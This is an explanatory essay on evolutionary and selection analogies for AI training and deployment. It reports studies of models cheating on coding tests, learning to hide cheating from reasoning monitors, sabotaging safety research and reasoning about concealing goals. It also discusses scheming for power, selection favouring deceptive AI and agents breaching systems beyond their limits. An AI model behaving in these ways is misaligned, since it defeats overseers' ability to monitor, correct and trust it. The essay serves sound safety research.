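Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, human-like abilities) that a better analogy compares evolution to engineers. The genome then corresponds to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. On this view, the relevant human evidence is how people come to value things during their lives, not how their genomes evolved.

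Byrnes expects difficult problems with goals in either case and says he does not know which route is safer. In a 2023 discussion, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he granted that evolution is a good example of one narrow point, that a system trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximising that reward. Lifetime learning provides examples too. Many people refuse a drug that would give them intense pleasure because they have come to care about their work and families, even though pleasure helped form those attachments.

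Quintin Pope, another critic, disputes what the change from ancestral to modern conditions shows. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that people learn throughout their lives, and those born today learn from modern surroundings. Nobody trained humans in the ancestral environment and then released the same humans into the modern one. Ancestral and modern humans should therefore be compared to two networks trained separately on different data, and it is no surprise if they behave differently.

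Pope also emphasises that evolution supervised this learning very little. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection adjusts the genome once per generation. To copy this arrangement, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it far more computation than the process supervising it, and let it run unchecked.

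This is a good reason not to treat contraception as a trained mind failing in new conditions. The human case is still relevant, because the inherited taste for sweetness stayed much the same while the surroundings changed. If engineers take evolution's place, that taste corresponds to a reward they have written, so a reward that produces good habits in familiar surroundings may produce bad ones elsewhere.

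Developers can also watch a system's behaviour and correct it, which natural selection could not do. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding, noting that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Developers have even finer control than breeders. However, extremely intelligent dogs might prefer to replace humans with better owners, and nothing in dogs' present behaviour rules this out.

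Developers can only correct behaviour that they see and recognise as bad. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI that understands its own training might behave well in order to gain power later. Training would then reward its good behaviour even though its goals were not good. He suggests using varied and difficult tests to correct a model's goals before it understands its situation, but warns that developers may not know when it begins to understand.

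A further objection is that evolution acted on values only indirectly, by selecting genomes that build brains, which then learn values. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have had it as a goal, and selection could not favour a goal that nobody had. A language model, by contrast, can explain both genetic fitness and what its developers want from it.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can understand a motive without having it, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk. Knowing what the developers want would also help a model pretend to want the same thing. The objection therefore shows that training could instil goals that evolution could not, but it doesn't show that training will do so.

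The same supplement argues that the differences between the two processes are a reason for pessimism. Natural selection had to work through a small genome, and genes for genuine friendliness were a simple way to make people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without genuine friendliness. This is a reasonable warning, but it also weakens the evolution argument, because the more the two processes differ, the less evidence human goals provide about the goals of AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise caution with biological analogies.

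Their pessimism then depends mainly on another claim, that many possible goals would produce good training results but very few of them would be good for humanity. Counting these goals does not show how likely each one is, because training does not pick among them at random. Carlsmith warns that people who argue this way can overlook how strongly training may select against some goals.

### Carlsmith's version of the comparison

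Carlsmith asks what would happen if human technology stayed at its present level while natural selection continued for far longer. People might come to value genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might pursue fitness to gain long-run power for their other values. These people would correspond to AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power.

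He then lists several differences that could spoil the comparison:

- Evolution did not act on values directly.
- Culture accumulates and ideas spread by a selection of their own, so human numbers depend on more than genes.
- Humans have no clear counterpart to an AI's possible future chance to escape its developers' control.

Carlsmith suggests making the case more like machine learning by imagining that evolution selected whole brains directly and that those brains already had all the relevant concepts. The case would be closer still if selection had worked this way from the beginning, and then people's values might already have been quite different by the time they discovered evolution. He has no firm view about which of the three outcomes to expect, and offers the comparison only to prompt intuition.

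His estimate for AI rests on other arguments. His personal judgement is that if common training methods produce a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans, there is about a 25% chance that it performs well largely as a way of seeking power. His main reason is that many different goals could make such behaviour worthwhile, provided it is an effective way to gain power.

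### Agents that learned the wrong thing

Experiments can test whether a trained system pursues what its developers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

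In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. Training levels had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Collecting every key had served the criterion well while keys were scarce, as the human taste for sugar had while sugar was scarce.

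In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind reported on an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a partner who knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as it collected penalties.

These agents show a gap between reward and learned behaviour, but they may not have a goal in Hubinger's sense. An agent that has learned to run to the right may contain no plan or objective. The experiments also made two aims coincide throughout training by design, so they show that such a gap can occur but not how often developers will create the same conditions by accident.

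The same training can even teach different things in different runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen, whose work Carlsmith cites, trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where word order matters, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Success on the training criterion was therefore weak evidence of which rule a copy had learned.

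### Models rewarded for cheating

More recent studies concern language models that write software. Developers often reward such a model when its program passes automatic tests, so the model can also gain a reward by getting around the tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe, for example, a model that learned during training to make programs quit before the tests ran.

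A second model that read the first one's written reasoning detected 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions. But when the researchers also penalised reasoning about cheating, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing its intentions in its reasoning. This weakens the objection that developers can correct the misbehaviour they see, because correction can also make misbehaviour harder to detect.

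Knowing what users want does not prevent cheating either. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, where it could often see the full scoring code, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating on one task matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

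The most detailed evidence on how cheating affects other behaviour comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, for instance in documents added to its training. They then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to behave badly in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests:

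- When asked to work on code for research into reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.
- When asked simply about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful goals in about half of its answers.
- After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

A change to the instructions largely prevented this spread. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The reward had not changed, so it alone cannot explain what the model learned. Neither evolution nor breeding would have suggested this remedy, because a breeder cannot change a dog's character by explaining why it was rewarded.

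In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked a model to solve problems under instructions that encouraged cheating, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without those instructions. The model then cheated more often than before. The honest answers had included more thinking about how to cheat, and training reinforced that thinking along with the correct results.

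These studies are much stronger evidence than the evolution analogy for the narrow claim that good training scores do not determine a system's goals. They do not show that models generally acquire one stable goal that they would pursue if they had more power. Anthropic's model had help learning to cheat, and preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. The results suggest that a gap between what training measures and what developers intend can be serious and still be reduced by ordinary research.

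### Poor science without cheats

Institutions can select for a measure in the same way. Donald Campbell, who revived the comparison between evolution and thought, warned in the 1970s that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. This can happen without anyone cheating, but some of the corruption is deliberate. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on standardised tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year.

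Smaldino and McElreath showed how in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), with a model of 100 laboratories that compete for success. It works in repeated rounds:

1. Each laboratory has a level of effort, which stands for careful methods, and a power, which is its chance of detecting a true effect.
2. A laboratory that makes more effort finishes fewer studies. Of the new hypotheses it tests, 10% are true.
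3. It earns credit for publishing positive findings, and in the basic version it cannot publish negative results on new hypotheses.
4. The oldest laboratory in a random group of ten closes. The one with the most credit in another random group of ten gets a successor, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

The chance that a laboratory reports an effect that isn't there is

false positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

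where W is power and e is effort. The chance that it starts a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. At the starting values, a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, the false positive rate is 5%, a conventional standard in many sciences. The formulas give these results for a laboratory that keeps its power at 0.8 and tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | False positive rate | Positive findings per 100 rounds | True findings among them | Share of findings that are false |
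|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 10 | 27% | 25.6 | 6.4 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many findings as the most careful one. It even publishes slightly more true findings, but readers cannot tell which ones are true. In the simulations, effort fell to its lowest level, although no laboratory changed its methods to gain credit. Methods varied blindly, and effort fell entirely because less careful laboratories had more successors, which Price's equation counts as selection.

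Repeating one another's experiments slowed the decline but did not stop it. In one test, effort fell even though half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times as much credit for a finding that failed to replicate as it gained for publishing a new one. Careless laboratories that escaped a check had the most credit, so they were the most likely to have successors.

Smaldino and McElreath collected evidence from real science in the form of 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of warnings. This fits the model but does not confirm it, because the model predicts that power declines until methods reach a low level. Power may have stayed flat because methods had already reached that level, or because habit and cost kept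 samples small without any selection.

Stewart and Plotkin replied in *The Natural Selection of Good Science* (2021) that the earlier model left out theory. In their version, laboratories can put effort into working out which hypotheses are likely to be true before testing them. Selection can then favour careful methods and keep false positives very low, even without replication. The outcome depends on what a laboratory can do to gain credit, so pressure to publish does not inevitably ruin science.

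Institutions can also change the criterion. Some journals accept a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which could explain part of the difference, but the rest is hard to explain unless the usual criterion filters out many negative results.

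### What an organisation's survival shows

Laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model survive by publishing, whether or not their findings are true. Other organisations' stated purposes may also have little to do with what keeps them going. A charity needs donors and a public agency needs a budget, but the people they are meant to help may control neither. In 1989 the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker described "permanently failing organisations", which perform badly for years but survive because employees, suppliers or local communities depend on them and resist their closure.

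An organisation can survive after achieving its purpose. Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. After an effective vaccine appeared in 1955, the charity kept its network of volunteers and turned to birth defects. It may have served the new cause well, but its survival alone does not show this, since the same volunteers could have kept it going by raising money for a less useful cause.

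An organisation's survival is better evidence that it serves its stated purpose when it quickly loses the support it needs if it fails at that purpose. A restaurant with many competitors and regular customers will soon lose money if its food is bad. But a research field may reward a false finding for years before anyone checks it, and by then the laboratory that published it may have trained the people who run several other laboratories.

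## What happens when AI systems themselves are selected?

Training changes the weights of one network. Once networks are released, the variants are whole AI systems, and companies, users and governments select among them by buying, copying, funding, building products on, banning or retiring them.

Suppose two models each account for half of the copies in use. One admits its mistakes in 80% of cases and the other in 60%. Users find the second more reassuring, and its share rises to 70%. The average rate across all copies then falls from 70% to 66%, although neither model's weights have changed. If the developers then retrain both models so that each admits its mistakes 10 percentage points more often, the average rises to 76%. In the Price equation, the users' choices give a selection term of −4 points and the retraining gives a transmission term of +10.

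### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it does. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts by checking Lewontin's three conditions:

- **Variation.** He expects many different AI systems, because armies, firms and private users want different things and can adapt a general model to their needs.
- **Heredity.** Developers modify old models, reuse data and designs, and imitate competitors. Even a model trained from scratch therefore resembles earlier ones.
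- **Differences in fitness.** People adopt useful systems more widely than useless ones. They may also adopt systems that only seem useful, and keep those that are troublesome to switch off.

These conditions are easy to meet, but they do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. A firm that uses the second kind of agent can sometimes make profits that its rivals forgo, and the rivals must then do the same or lose business.

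He also argues that the processes that lead animals to help one another would not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer. Animals often help relatives because they share genes, but AI systems would have far more in common with one another than with people. Selection between groups would not protect people either, because a group of AI systems alone would do better than a mixed group once people contributed nothing.

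Hendrycks believes that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to neural networks because they perform better, even though they are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for ability, but not that selfish systems outcompete helpful ones. In one of his own examples, the more helpful product won. Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better for users, despite the advantages that Microsoft's monopoly gave its browser.

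### Breeders and feral animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that we can infer from this what the systems will be like. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too, since dogs differ in temperament, pass it on and leave different numbers of puppies. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or prevent them from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from a narrower one, in which nobody guides the selection.

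They rely on a scheme by Peter Godfrey-Smith in which being Darwinian is a matter of degree. AI development is far from the standard case. Developers borrow ideas from rival product lines, so one version can descend from several lines, and a new version may differ greatly from the last. Most importantly, the people who choose between versions have some understanding of what they are choosing.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard current AI systems as domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They stress that domestication does not make the systems safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army might select the AI systems that kill most effectively.

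The comparison with dogs is most convincing when a single breeder controls reproduction and can see the trait in question. A market has many buyers, and none of them controls the overall result. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition need not produce selfish AI, and they compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation. However, competition is a weaker safeguard against faults that buyers cannot see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but the customers of an AI financial adviser may never discover that it gave them bad advice.

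An AI system might also understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from the designers. This is a fair reply about selfish systems, but selection could still favour systems that deceive people without any selfish motive, if deception makes them look better to the people choosing among them.

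Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour selfishness if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry explains that feral AI would be hard to remove because the copies best at evading destruction would survive to reproduce, much as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

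According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would be hard to achieve for models whose weights anyone can download, and it would not determine what the people in control select for.

### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models an arrangement between domestication and ferality, in which AI programs design their own successors but people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. A program's fitness, f, is this allocation. If yₙ is the amount of program n in the population and Qₘₙ is the probability that its next design is program m, then

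new amount of m = Σ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ

where the sum covers all existing programs. A mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one, but in this model no program ever designs one of its own ancestors. The possible designs form a tree, and the population moves along its branches in one direction only.

Fitness doesn't necessarily rise in this model, even though people favour the better programs. If each program designs just one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation because people have nothing better to choose.

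Programs that do well at first may lose in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After four generations, B's line is larger, and after 20 it makes up 99.9% of the combined total. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

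Harris shows that average fitness can fluctuate for ever even if every program has a steady chance of copying itself, because the copies may go on to design worse programs. To guarantee that fitness settles at a high level, he assumes what he calls locking, in which every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and all its descendants are identical to it. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average approaches the highest value that any line of designs can reach.

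For example, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring become locked in each generation, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 will eventually outgrow it, and locked lines with higher fitness will outgrow that one.

A developer who keeps an old model unchanged while trying new ones does something similar. But the old model is a reliable reserve only if its fitness stays the same, and that fitness may fall when customers' needs change or a rival appears. Harris leaves out competition and communication between AI systems, and how they respond to human behaviour. His result also applies to nearly all of the population rather than every member, so high average fitness would not make people safe if a single program could cause a catastrophe.

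In the model, selection can also favour deception. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If ability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 4, the highest possible fitness is 10. Under locking, average fitness approaches 10, which is possible only if both parts approach their limits. This can happen without any program having a selfish motive, as long as evaluators reward what impresses them.

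This result depends on the assumptions that deception adds to fitness and evolves independently of ability. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut their computing power, selection would work against deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs might still cheat on the tests, as OpenAI's o3 did in METR's trials.

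### Selection by imperfect tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examined how much damage imperfect tests could do. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief is scored on how good it makes the model look on a test and on its real value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test results leave more copies, while real value has no direct effect on selection.

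In the simplest version, the two scores have a correlation of ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This makes 25% of beliefs deceptive if test scores are unrelated to real value, 10% if the correlation is 0.8 and none if it is perfect. With unrelated scores, the share after selection was about 35%. The average test result was between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, but average real value ranged from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one, so a developer who saw only the test results could hardly have told a worthless population from a valuable one.

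Eicher then tried several remedies in a more complex version. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and real value fell by 0.06. When evaluators became steadily better at recognising real value, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test results fell by 0.10. Combining both remedies with mutation, which randomly replaced some beliefs, worked best, with real value rising by 0.12 and the share of deceptive beliefs falling by 8.7 points.

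Eicher concludes that this combination improved all three measures, but the paper's figures show that test results only stayed level. Mutation alone raised them by 0.15, so it may have just offset the loss caused by stricter evaluation. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so we cannot tell which of them are necessary to the combination. The simulation also assumes better evaluators, whereas real developers would have to learn how to recognise harmful behaviour that looks good.

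### Why would helping people pay?

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people but reproduce less as a result. They call a copy of an AI system aligned if it uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, and self-directed if it uses them all to replicate.

The difficulty is the same as with the irrigation ditches. If aligned systems make people richer and people then build more computers, self-directed systems can use those computers too. Helping people gives a line of AI systems an advantage over other lines only if people reward that line in particular.

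Lo and Zhao suggest that such a reward could work like insurance. Copies of the same model may share weights and data centres, so one failure can disable many of them at once. If people then restore the aligned copies first, a lineage with some aligned copies will recover better than one with none.

In the following made-up example, self-directed copies double in number each normal year and aligned ones increase by half. Each line keeps the same mixture of the two from year to year. The table shows how many times its original size a line reaches after four normal years and one year of failure, under three arrangements:

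| Aligned share of the line | People restore all aligned copies and 10% of the others | People restore half of all copies | The line restores 60% of its copies itself, and people restore the remaining aligned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 5.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

In this model, a line that mixes aligned and unaligned copies grows fastest when people restore mainly the aligned ones. If people restore copies without distinguishing between the two kinds, or if AI systems can recover largely without human help, the line with no aligned copies grows fastest. Alignment that puts a copy at a disadvantage therefore survives only if people direct their help mainly to aligned copies and AI systems still depend on that help.

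Both conditions may disappear. AI systems may become better at restoring themselves, or so numerous that people can restore only a small fraction. Checking how AI systems behave also takes effort, and people who leave this work to others still benefit from it. Even if some alignment survives, it may not be enough to keep the human population from declining. But if AI systems cannot recover without people, they also weaken as the human population shrinks, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions this prevents them from driving humanity to extinction.

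Weak penalties for self-directed AI systems change little, but if evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones can make appearing aligned or evading control more advantageous than complying. Alignment that depends on restrictions can also erode after the restrictions end.

These conclusions come from equations, not from observations of AI populations. Their central assumption is that helping people reduces the number of copies of an AI line, which is doubtful at present. Companies run more copies of a model when customers pay for it, so models that help customers usually spread more. The assumption is more plausible where an AI system's work affects people who do not pay for it, or where customers cannot tell whether it has helped them.

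### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could do people's work more cheaply, people might gradually lose influence, without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

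A government that depends on taxes from wages, for instance, has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. It also has to consider whether its soldiers would obey an order to fire on a crowd. A government with income from automated industries and an automated police force would have neither concern. Citizens might still vote, but they would have less power to resist if the government ignored the result.

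Competition could push institutions in this direction even if few people wanted it. A firm that automates its work can undercut competitors that don't, and a state that refuses to automate its army may fear rivals that automate theirs. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the need for human work is a quasi-parameter, a condition that seems fixed while the institutions that depend on it gradually change it.

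One objection is that people can have power without being useful as workers. Pensioners can vote, and shareholders receive dividends without working for the firm. If people own the AI systems and those systems do what their owners want, automation could make people richer without reducing their control. The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to people who own something. Property and voting rights also rely on courts and police, which are among the institutions that might stop depending on people.

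Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing citizens' work, so they provide a partial test of whether governments neglect people whose work they can do without. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over long periods, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. The evidence therefore does not support a simple rule that governments neglect such people. It is also an imperfect guide to full automation, because even oil states need human soldiers and officials.

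### How near are these conditions?

Harris says that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, but he gives no figures. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. This self-reported figure indicates how many agents can work at once, but it does not measure how much AI systems contribute to designing their successors.

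Harris's model may already describe part of current practice, but people still control the computing power and decide which designs to train and release. His warning about deception can apply with less automation, because developers and customers already choose between systems partly by how good their answers seem.

The conditions for feral evolution, in which AI systems evolve without human control, are further off. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can act outside the limits their developers set. To evolve, they would also have to keep copying themselves, pass on variations and obtain computing power for many generations while people tried to stop them.
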